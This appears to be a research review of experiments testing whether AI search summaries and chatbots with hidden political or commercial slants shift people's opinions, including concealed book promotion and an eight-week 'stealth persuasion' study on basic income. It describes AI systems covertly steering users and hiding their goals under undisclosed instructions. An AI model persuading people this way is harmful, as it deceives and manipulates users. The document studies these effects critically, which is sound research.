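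The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, whose answers moved by 0.17 points. For liberals, the Bayesian analysis strongly supported no effect. The liberal summaries moved conservatives by 0.19 points, about as much as they moved liberals, which is hard to explain if readers simply resist framings that go against their politics.

Shu and colleagues also suggest that the model itself may lean liberal, so that its conservative texts came out weaker or less convincing. GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote both versions, and a model with a different lean might well reverse the pattern.

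### One-sided summaries on a search page

In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, people read much less AI text, about a hundred words. The researchers recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025 and showed each of them a mock results page on raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. The control group saw only these twelve results. The other participants also saw a GPT-4o summary of either the benefits or the harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

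According to the summary of benefits, raw milk "retains its full nutritional profile" because it is unpasteurised, but according to the summary of harms, pasteurisation kills germs "while preserving milk's nutritional content". These statements can hardly both be right, so the search experiment tested something a little different from the history experiment, in which the researchers kept the facts accurate and varied only the framing. Xu and colleagues told participants afterwards if their page had contained false information.

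Participants rated the product or practice on six-point scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The average rating was 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 among people who saw a summary of benefits, and 3.05 among people who saw a summary of harms. Participants also said how likely they were to consume the product and whether they supported a policy to restrict it.

| Outcome | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits: top vs middle | Harms: top vs middle |
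|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.10 (n.s.) | −0.17 |
| Intention | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 | 0.08 (n.s.) | −0.11 (n.s.) |
| Policy | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.23 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.07 (n.s.) |

(Here "n.s." means not statistically significant.)

Xu and colleagues presumably reversed the scale for their policy score. They describe the score as support for restrictions, with statements such as that the law should limit sales of raw milk. Taken literally, the negative effect would mean that reading about the harms of raw milk reduced support for restricting it, but they treat the result as a move towards the summary's side.

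Xu and colleagues count the effects on intentions and policy as confirmed because a joint test of the two kinds of summary was significant for all three outcomes. But the joint test was not in their preregistered plan, which compared each kind of summary with the control group separately. In those comparisons, a summary of benefits made people think better of raw milk or sweeteners but did not make them significantly more likely to say they would consume them.

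The effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in size for any outcome, so the data do not quite support the conclusion that warnings persuade better than praise. The clearest difference was that people who saw the summary of harms found it more useful than people who saw the summary of benefits found theirs, though they did not trust it more.

### What the summary added to the page

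The summary only repeated one side's results, which were already on the page. This made an evenly balanced page favor that side, and people's opinions shifted toward it.

Xu and colleagues argue that the extra text did not matter in itself, because time spent on the page did not differ significantly among the five groups. But people in the control group spent 86 seconds on the page on average, and people with a summary spent about 99. A calculation from the published averages suggests that this difference would have been significant if pages with a summary had been compared directly with pages without one. Many people seem to have read the summary in addition to what they would have read anyway.

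Any prominent paragraph that repeated one side of the page might have had the same effect, whoever wrote it. The researchers would have needed a group that saw the same paragraph under a human name to tell whether the AI mattered, and a group that saw a balanced summary to tell whether summaries in general shift opinions. Real summaries may be more balanced than the ones in this experiment. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 news summaries from three browsers and found that they were broadly accurate and reduced political bias.

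Even a balanced summary can influence readers. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated social media threads, some with an AI summary of the main lines of argument. When a thread was polarised, this summary gave readers a false impression of balance, and they changed their opinions less than they otherwise would have. Another kind of summary, which showed the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed, pushed readers towards the majority more than the comments alone did. An AI summary can therefore affect opinions by reducing how much they change, and an experiment that only measures movement towards a slant would miss this effect.

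### Anchoring, new information and trust

As anchoring would predict, summaries influenced attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle. A summary of benefits raised the average rating by 0.46 points at the top and 0.31 in the middle. A summary of harms lowered it by 0.51 points at the top and 0.26 in the middle. Moving the summary down the page therefore removed about a third to a half of its effect on attitudes, though only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Intentions and views on policy did not depend significantly on position.

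About 78% of participants who had the summary at the top of the page said they had noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those who had it in the middle. This gap is too small for skipped summaries to explain the loss of a third or more of the effect. People may have read the summary less carefully in the middle, or it may have influenced them less because they had already seen several results on both sides. The second explanation is close to what anchoring and primacy predict.

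Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) use the word "anchor" for a related effect in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*. In two experiments on simulated social media, people who saw an AI summary of a conversation wrote comments that were closer in meaning to the summary. Their comments were also of higher quality, but they participated less. A summary can therefore steer what people talk about, but the experiments with writing assistants make clear that this is separate from changing what they believe.

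New information is a weaker explanation. The summary could at most have drawn attention to facts that readers would otherwise have skimmed past. If that were the cause, the effect should have been largest among people who knew little about the topic.

Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had less effect on the attitudes of people who were more familiar with the topic. Each additional point of familiarity, on a six-point scale, reduced the effect by about 0.19 points, half the average effect. Familiarity made no significant difference to how far summaries of harms shifted attitudes. Summaries of harms had, if anything, more influence on the intentions of people who knew the topic well, though this could easily be chance.

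One possible reason is that people familiar with raw milk or sweeteners already like them better, so praise can raise their opinion less and a warning can lower it more. If this is right, the familiarity result is little evidence about the effect of new information. To check this, the researchers would have needed participants' opinions from before they saw the page.

The results for trust in AI were more consistent. Among people who said they generally trust AI to be accurate, summaries of benefits raised attitudes and intentions more, and summaries of harms lowered intentions and policy scores more, as the explanation requires. However, trust made no significant difference to the effect of summaries of harms on attitudes, the outcome that summaries otherwise influenced most.

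There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants rated their trust in AI after seeing the page, so some may have reported more trust because the summary had just convinced them. People who trust AI may also be easier for anyone to persuade. Xu and colleagues ran 24 tests of whether familiarity or trust altered the effect of a summary's presence or position. Six were significant at the usual level, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the pattern is therefore probably real, but it is hard to say which of the six results would replicate.

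Labelling texts at random comes closer to a proper test of trust. In the history experiment, Karell and colleagues told half of the participants whether an AI or a human had written their text. This made no significant difference to how much people remembered from the AI summaries. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave about 180 US participants news articles that a language model had rewritten with different degrees of emotion and balance. Telling readers about the model made the articles seem slightly more trustworthy. But the study measured how people perceived the articles, not whether their opinions on the news changed.

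### Searching at home

Although Xu and colleagues asked people to browse a page, only about three quarters of those shown a summary said they had noticed and read it. The published effects are averages over everyone shown one, so if only those who reported reading it were influenced, their shift was about a third larger. Some of the others may have read the summary without recognising it as AI-written, since its label was small. In the history experiment, the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a text of several paragraphs. That makes sense in a test of what the text can do, but it means the results describe people who kept reading, whereas people who look something up at home can stop after a sentence or two.

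Showing every participant a fixed page also means that they don't choose their own search terms, as they would in a real search. A person who types "raw milk benefits" will get a different page from one who types "raw milk dangers", so someone who already likes raw milk may tend to see summaries that agree with them. This would reinforce opinions more often than change them, but an experiment can't detect that pattern if it randomly assigns the stance each participant reads.

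In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether AI summaries change how often people click on search results. As they explain in ProMarket, more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. The extension hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people clicked through to unpaid results 39.8% less often when a summary appeared, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%.

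Agarwal and Sen did not measure opinions, but their result suggests that the laboratory search experiment may understate the influence of a summary when it is one-sided and the full articles are not. Participants in the laboratory had no working links, so the summary could not keep them from opening a source, as it can at home.

The experiment's invented web addresses could also have inflated its effects. Xu and colleagues used them so that no participant would favour a source for its reputation. A real results page on raw milk might show a warning from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention right below a summary of benefits, and some readers would presumably believe the agency over the summary. Xu and colleagues have since run a study with working links, which was under review when they published this one.

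How often people encounter such summaries on political subjects is a separate question. Few of the 1,912 people who read about the Seattle General Strike would have looked it up on their own. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep reading relatively little political news even as AI use spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to bring about.

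## Experiments with chatbots whose slant is undisclosed

Unlike a summary on a search page, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Four experiments tested whether talking with a slanted chatbot changes people's opinions or choices when they haven't been told about the slant. Some participants were looking up an obscure law and others were shopping for a book, so some results are more relevant than others to people who did not ask for advice.

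### Unfamiliar policies and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each of them a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The liberal and conservative slants came from hidden instructions. Participants knew only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks.

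In one task, people gave their opinions on two policies that few Americans know much about, asked the chatbot about them, and then gave their opinions again. One was the kind of policy conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage (which has stricter grounds for divorce) or a foreign policy that disregards allies. The other was the kind liberals usually support, either zoning for multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking).

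One Republican who used the conservative chatbot at first agreed with expanding multifamily zoning, because it would help people who cannot afford to buy a home. The chatbot kept bringing up opponents' arguments about traffic, crowding and property values. The participant called these great points and ended up strongly disagreeing with the policy.

The table compares each slanted chatbot with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the conservative side.

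| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79 | 0.19 (n.s.) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 0.01 (n.s.) | 1.44 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 0.20 (n.s.) | 1.42 |

These numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a larger shift in one direction. A coefficient of 0.98 means the odds were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral chatbot, and 1.42 means about four times as high. Dividing by 1.8, a common rough conversion, gives between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations for the significant effects. These are standard deviations of the change in people's answers, not of their opinions, so the effects can't be compared with those of the writing assistants.

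Participants changed their views even when the chatbot argued against their own party's usual position. Fisher and colleagues see this as a challenge to research on how firmly people hold political beliefs, but the topics make it a weak test. Between 53% and 75% of participants, depending on the party and the type of policy, had never heard of the policy, so they had no firm belief to change.

The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on support for policies that liberals usually favor. Democrats and Republicans who talked with the neutral chatbot also moved towards supporting these policies, which left little room for the liberal chatbot to increase support further. Because every participant talked with a version of the model, the experiment cannot show whether the neutral version leaned left or whether the policies appeal to people once they learn about them.

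In the other task, the same participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from schools and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 3.0 more to public safety and 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved money the other way, mostly from public safety to schools. In both cases, about $8.40 of every $100 went from one party's priorities to the other's.

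These are changes from people's own first proposals, and some of them might have happened with any chatbot. Twelve of the 16 differences from the neutral chatbot (across two parties, two slants and four services) were statistically significant.

All three chatbots used similar persuasive techniques, but they emphasised different things. The conservative one stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed fairness and vulnerable residents. They also made outright recommendations. When one Democrat proposed an equal split, the liberal chatbot replied that it made sense to give more to schools and welfare. The participant raised both from 25% to 35% and cut public safety to 10%.

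### Awareness of the bias

After both tasks, 54% of the people who had used a slanted chatbot said the AI models were likely or definitely biased. The question raised the possibility of bias, and people were not asked which way the models leaned. Some people would probably call any AI biased, so the share who recognised the actual slant may have been lower.

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected people, but their analysis could easily have missed such an effect. It tested whether people who noticed moved further left or right than people who did not. If noticing halved the influence of both chatbots, users of the liberal chatbot who noticed its bias would end up further right than those who did not, and users of the conservative chatbot who noticed would end up further left. These differences would largely cancel out.

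On the policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved further left than other Democrats. This was reported as a sign that knowing about AI slightly reduced the chatbots' influence, but the estimate again combines users of all three versions, so it does not show that these Democrats resisted the chatbots better.

Random assignment is a better way to study awareness. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, ChatGPT was less persuasive when researchers first told participants that it leaned towards the opposing party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar effect from a general warning.

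### Voters in the 2024 election

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied models that had not been told which side to take. In May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to include their own views on both candidates' policies in every reply, but did not ask them to persuade anyone.

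All three models favoured Biden, even when talking with Trump supporters. The direction of the slant therefore came from the models' latent bias, but the instructions made them express it. Without those instructions, a model might have declined to judge the candidates or described both more evenly.

Before and after the conversation, voters divided 100 points between the candidates to show how strongly they leaned towards each. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 overall, from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters, and from 50 to 54.2 among voters with no preference. It stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters, where there was little room to rise.

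If everyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points is counted as voting for that candidate, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This sounds much larger than a rise of 1.6 points, but only 36 of the 695 voters changed category. Of the 66 with no preference, 16 ended up leaning towards Biden and two towards Trump. Thirteen Trump supporters and five Biden supporters stopped favouring their candidate. This calculation counts a move from 50 to 51 as a whole vote, but the lead still grew from 0.7 to 4.0 points when Potter and colleagues treated everyone between 30 and 70 as undecided.

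The effect also seemed to depend on participants' attitudes to AI. Biden's average rose by 2.6 points among people who were more excited than concerned about AI, and by 1.0 among people who distrusted it. Unlike in the search experiment, participants stated their attitudes to AI before the conversation, so it cannot have caused the difference in attitudes. However, people who are excited about AI may simply be easier to persuade.

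### What the writing group can rule out

Another 240 voters, instead of talking with a model, wrote an explanation of their preference and their thoughts on both candidates' policies on the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign affairs. After adjusting for starting point, voters who talked with a model moved further towards Biden than this group did, by 1.5 points with Llama 3, 1.7 with Claude and 2.3 with GPT-4.

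Opinions varied widely because most voters leaned almost entirely towards one candidate or the other. The published averages imply a standard deviation of at least 40 points, so these effects were at most about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. The writing assistants had much larger effects, though attitudes to well-known presidential candidates are also harder to change than attitudes to social media.

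The comparison shows that neither writing about the candidates for a few minutes nor answering the same question twice explains the shift. Most of the writing group took part on different days from the others, so the two groups were not fully randomised. This probably matters little, because the survey measured how each person changed within a single session.

Comparison with the writing group cannot show which part of the conversation caused the shift, because those voters received no new information and did not talk to an AI. The models' slant towards Biden may have persuaded people, but so may facts about his record that would also have come up in an even-handed conversation. A few people may also have gone along with the model out of politeness, which could not happen in the writing group.

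Ratings of the candidates suggest that slant was only part of the explanation. On a ten-point scale, people's feelings towards Biden improved by 0.28 points after the conversation, and their feelings towards Trump by 0.12. Neither rating changed significantly in the writing group. Hearing something good about both men may have made people warmer towards both, in which case the slant would explain only why Biden gained more.

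To isolate the effect of the slant, the researchers would have needed a group that talked with a balanced version of the same model, like the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Adding a group whose model favoured Trump would have shown whether the effect changes direction with the slant.

### Results from later models

Companies have since replaced all the models in these two experiments. Most later research measures how well a model persuades when instructed to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested chatbots instructed to argue against people's existing views on issues such as the minimum wage. Such research does not show whether the default slant of newer models influences voters.

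*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) supports the finding that people can move towards the views of a chatbot they disagree with. The study had 83 participants. Of those who talked with a chatbot that always opposed their view, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot. The difference was only just statistically significant in this small sample, and the opposing chatbot did not differ significantly from one that always agreed.

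Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had only a tiny effect, so hidden slant does not have a strong effect in every setting, even with newer models.

### Defence spending

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested chatbots on defence spending, an issue on which many people already have a view. They asked 336 US adults to rate, from 1 to 8, whether the country should spend less or more. After talking with a GPT-4 chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for an increase or stayed neutral, each person gave a second rating. The chatbots used the same accurate facts, and the two that argued for a side appealed to fiscal responsibility.

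Average support rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured an increase. It fell by 0.25 points with the neutral one and by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts. The difference from the neutral chatbot was significant for the one that favoured an increase (0.43 points) but not for the one that favoured cuts (0.19 points).

When the researchers instead compared each group's answers before and after the conversation, the only significant change was in the group whose chatbot argued for cuts. The two results are compatible because people who talked with the neutral chatbot also moved towards lower spending, so part of the fall in the group whose chatbot argued for cuts might have happened anyway. Wise and colleagues write that both slanted chatbots shifted preferences compared with the neutral one, but their tests support this only for the chatbot that favoured an increase.

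The groups did not differ significantly in their views on other spending, including national security and schools. The conversations seem to have affected one budget preference but not people's wider political outlook.

Wise and colleagues also report that many people hardened their views when the chatbot challenged their values. The evidence for this backfire effect is thin. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted higher spending after talking with the chatbot that favoured cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after talking with the neutral one. The researchers counted 32 of 62 liberals as hardening their opposition to the chatbot that favoured an increase, but those 32 had kept the same rating. Only seven of the 62 lowered theirs. The researchers inferred the hardening largely from what people wrote, and some had already chosen the lowest rating, so they could not go lower.

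The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited because they had connection problems, sent fewer than six messages or did not finish the survey. If people who disliked what the chatbot said tended to leave early, those who remained would look easier to persuade than the original sample.

### What concealment costs

Hiding its slant could make a chatbot more persuasive, because people have less reason to resist, or less persuasive, because it has to hold back. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with shoppers who were seeking help with a choice. The results are therefore not evidence about how chatbots influence people who did not seek advice, but they are still useful because they compare concealed and unconcealed persuasion within a single conversation.

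The 2,012 participants, who all read e-books regularly, each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and expected to receive it. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

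When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did, and nobody had told these shoppers about the sponsorship. When the chatbot had to hide that it was promoting anything, the figure fell by 20.5 percentage points, to 40.7%. Concealment therefore removed about 60% of the increase that persuasion had produced over listing the books first.

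Only 14.6% of shoppers with the concealed version said they had noticed bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot promoted books without hiding it. The published figures imply that about 10% reported bias even when the chatbot only changed the order. Concealed persuasion therefore made few more people suspicious, but it had a large effect on shoppers' choices.

Concealment weakened the persuasion because the models wrote differently. Without concealment, they used an average of 67 more words to describe sponsored books than other books, and they often described the other books flatly or added warnings about them. With concealment, the difference was 29 words, and flat descriptions of other books were much less common. Salvi and colleagues estimate that measurable differences in the text account for more than 90% of the gap in persuasion. This is a statistical association and may not be causal,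 because the models adapted their wording to each shopper and some shoppers may have been easier to persuade.

Playing down the alternatives predicted success better than praising the sponsored book. This kind of slant is hard for shoppers to notice because they would need to know what the chatbot could have said about the other books.

These effects may be smaller for more important choices. At the end, shoppers could swap their book for one dollar, and between 61% and 70% did so in every version. Many probably did not care much which book they chose, which would make them easy to steer. The concealed and unconcealed versions also ran about two weeks apart as parts of separate studies, though that seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

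*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) found a similar trade-off in what models write. When open-source models did not have to hide their goal, they pushed customers towards it in 54.1% of replies. When they had to hide it, the share fell to 26.2% with one style of concealment, and to 21.4% and 41.6% with two others. These figures do not measure how customers reacted.

A company might accept weaker persuasion if it kept users happier. Velez and colleagues examined 437 conversations in which the participant had not mentioned basic income but the stealth chatbot brought it up in its first reply. They then instructed a model to persuade openly and had it answer the same opening messages. Another model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of those where the openly persuasive reply mentioned basic income. No user compared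 the two replies, so these results are only predictions of what users like.

### How close the tasks come to ordinary use

The policy task in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues comes closest to looking something up. About 81% of participants began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. But participants had to send at least three messages, and the researchers had just asked them for their opinion. By the second policy, they knew they would be asked again. Someone who looks up a policy such as covenant marriage at home may never form an opinion on it.

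The same people used the same chatbots in the budget task, but this time the instructions told them to get advice, and 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion on how to divide the money. The large shifts in this task mostly show that people take advice from a slanted adviser.

The voters in the study by Potter and colleagues did not ask whom to vote for, but they knew that the conversation was about Biden and Trump, and the model had instructions to stay on that subject. The defence chatbots likewise steered conversations towards the military budget. In everyday use, people can change the subject or close the window when a chatbot starts giving its views on a candidate.

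The book shoppers had a more natural task and could ask for whatever they liked, but they wanted recommendations. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has no reason to weigh its remarks about defence spending in the same way and may skip them.

Telling people to discuss an issue also guarantees that they encounter the slant. In many ordinary conversations, a chatbot with a hidden political goal could not raise the issue without seeming odd.

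## An eight-week field experiment in everyday chatbot use

Most experiments on persuasion by language models present an argument once, to people who have agreed to read or discuss it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this reliance on one-off scenarios, because real campaigns often rely on repetition. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested repeated persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, paid thousands of people to use it on topics they chose, and gave some of them a version with a hidden political goal.

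### Three groups and one hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who stayed in the study were more Democratic and voted more often than the average registered voter in these states.

Like commercial chatbots, this one could search the web, read uploaded files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI could bring a document from it describing their preferences. For about four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers wanted it to be familiar before it began to argue, since people may trust a familiar assistant more. Average trust rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

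On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The stealth group (1,422 people) got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income. The control group (1,106) and the overt group (632) got the same chatbot without the instruction. In the final survey eight weeks later, the overt group had one openly persuasive conversation, while the other two groups had a conversation about autumn. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

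The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. The model could then explain basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to mention basic income. A second model checked whether the insertions seemed natural, and before the user saw a reply, the software deleted any closing paragraph that seemed forced.

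Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have a settled view of it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### How much argument reached people

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and, a week later, put suggested questions about economic and financial topics on its home page. All three groups got these additions. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the stealth group. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

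The chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly two per person. In these conversations, the sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Multiplying the 54 words by the number of these conversations per person suggests that the average member of the stealth group read about 120 words on the policy in eight weeks, little more than half of what the overt group read in one sitting. The estimate is rough because a few unusually long passages barely affect a median.

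Some mentions included no argument for the chatbot's assigned side. According to an automatic classifier, the chatbot argued that side at least once to only 44% of the stealth group.

The chatbots also inserted arguments for basic income more often than arguments against it, although the researchers had tuned the instruction to make the two equally common. People whose chatbot favoured the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for people whose chatbot opposed it. The opposing arguments were often weaker too, because the chatbot tended to acknowledge the policy's supposed benefits before expressing doubts.

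Many other issues would have come up even less often. On this platform, immigration came up in only 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday matters of money and work.

### The two effects

In the final survey, 2,566 people said how much they agreed that the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income. The stealth estimate uses their answers from before the short chat, and the overt estimate uses their answers to the same questions after it.

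| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (n.s.) | 21 |

The shift of 0.034 is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.025), which is used to detect only movement towards the chatbot's side. A two-sided test would double the *p*-value to about 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. The researchers had registered the one-sided test in advance, which is reasonable when a theory predicts the direction. Still, the evidence that stealth persuasion had any effect is fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, since even 0.069 is only about a fifth of the overt effect.

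For the yes-or-no item, the researchers counted support for $1,500 a month as a vote for the proposal and every other answer as a vote against it. The interval for stealth persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the 21-to-1 ratio is much less reliable than the two separate estimates. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on research into overt persuasion, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

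Seven weekly surveys during the treatment period each included one of the basic income questions. None showed a detectable shift, and the estimates did not grow over time. However, there were only about two mentions per person in eight weeks, so an effect had little chance to build through repetition.

### The overt conversation beside earlier research

The overt conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100. This is close to what earlier research would predict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. UK adults talked with a model instructed to persuade them, for about nine minutes and seven turns on average. Their opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by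 15.2 among those who had disagreed with the model's position at first. If the overt conversation about basic income had also had little effect, the explanation might have been that the participants were stubborn or that the topic was a poor choice.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with claims that someone could check. Conversations contained 5.6 such claims on average, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An aside of one or two sentences has room for very few, which is a likely reason why brief asides would work less well. The researchers called people's willingness to sit through long political discussions outside a survey a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion.

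Back-and-forth conversation was less essential. In the same research, a single 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. The message therefore achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect with no chance for readers to raise objections and get a response. This matters for AI summaries, which people also read without replying, although the message in this experiment was openly persuasive.

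### From assignment to exposure

The shift of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone in the stealth group, including people who never saw the arguments, with the other two groups. A company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions would also fail to reach many of its users, so this is the right figure for predicting how much such a company could shift its users' opinions overall. But it understates the arguments' effect on the people who saw them.

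Simply comparing those people with the control group would not solve the problem. Someone who often discusses money and jobs with a chatbot is more likely to meet the arguments, and may also hold different views on basic income. The complier effect avoids this by using only the difference that random assignment created:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ increase in the share of people who met the arguments

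Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If about half the group never met an argument and so could not have moved, the other half must have moved about twice as far as the average. Dividing the average shift of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.067 (the published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068).

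This calculation needs two assumptions. The first, the *exclusion restriction*, is that the hidden instruction could influence opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This may not be strictly true, because some people saw only a hedged mention, which could have influenced them a little. If so, 0.068 is probably slightly too high. The second, *monotonicity*, is that anyone who would have seen such arguments without the instruction would also have seen them with it. This is easy to accept, since fewer than 1% of the control group saw such an argument.

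Dividing by 0.51 roughly doubles both the estimate and its uncertainty, so the evidence is no stronger. The interval for the complier effect runs from about zero to 0.136.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If the stealth campaign had failed only because some people never received an argument, those who did should have moved about as far as people in the overt conversation. The average for the whole stealth group would then have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, but the actual average was less than a fifth of that.

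Velez and colleagues also checked this by replaying each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction in place and counting how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The count predicted who would have many openings during the experiment itself. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But stealth persuasion did not change the opinions of people with many predicted openings any more than those of people with few.

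This is good evidence that an aside was much less persuasive than an overt conversation. If the two had been equally persuasive, the top third would have moved almost 0.4 standard deviations further than the bottom third. But the result does little to show that additional asides have no effect. The average participant had about 1.2 such conversations and moved by 0.034 standard deviations. If the shift grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, a difference the experiment was too small to detect. People with many openings may also have thought more about the economy and so been harder to persuade.

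The amount of stealth argument may have mattered. Opponents of basic income, whose chatbot argued for it more often and with fewer concessions, moved by 0.057 standard deviations. Supporters, whose chatbot argued against it, moved by 0.022. In the overt conversation, supporters moved more, by 0.42 compared with 0.22 among opponents. So the group that was harder to persuade openly seems to have moved further when it got more of the stealth arguments. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference could be chance.

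### How quickly the influence faded

The overt group answered the questions right after their conversation. People in the stealth group might have read their last argument about basic income several weeks before answering, so part of the tenfold gap could be because the effect had faded.

Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents who had an opening for basic income within 24 hours of completing the final survey. An opening was anything a participant wrote that could lead the chatbot to raise the policy, so the researchers could identify openings in the control group too. Among these respondents, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, and the complier effect was 0.14. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, the intent-to-treat effect fell to 0.059.

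Fading would produce this pattern, but the researchers warn against treating the estimates as causal, because the groups depend on what participants chose to discuss. People who talked about money or work on the day of the survey may have done so often. Dividing 0.099 by 0.14 implies that about 70% of them saw an argument at some point in the eight weeks, compared with about half of all respondents. They therefore had more exposure overall, as well as a more recent opening. Across the experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening, so an opening did not guarantee an argument.

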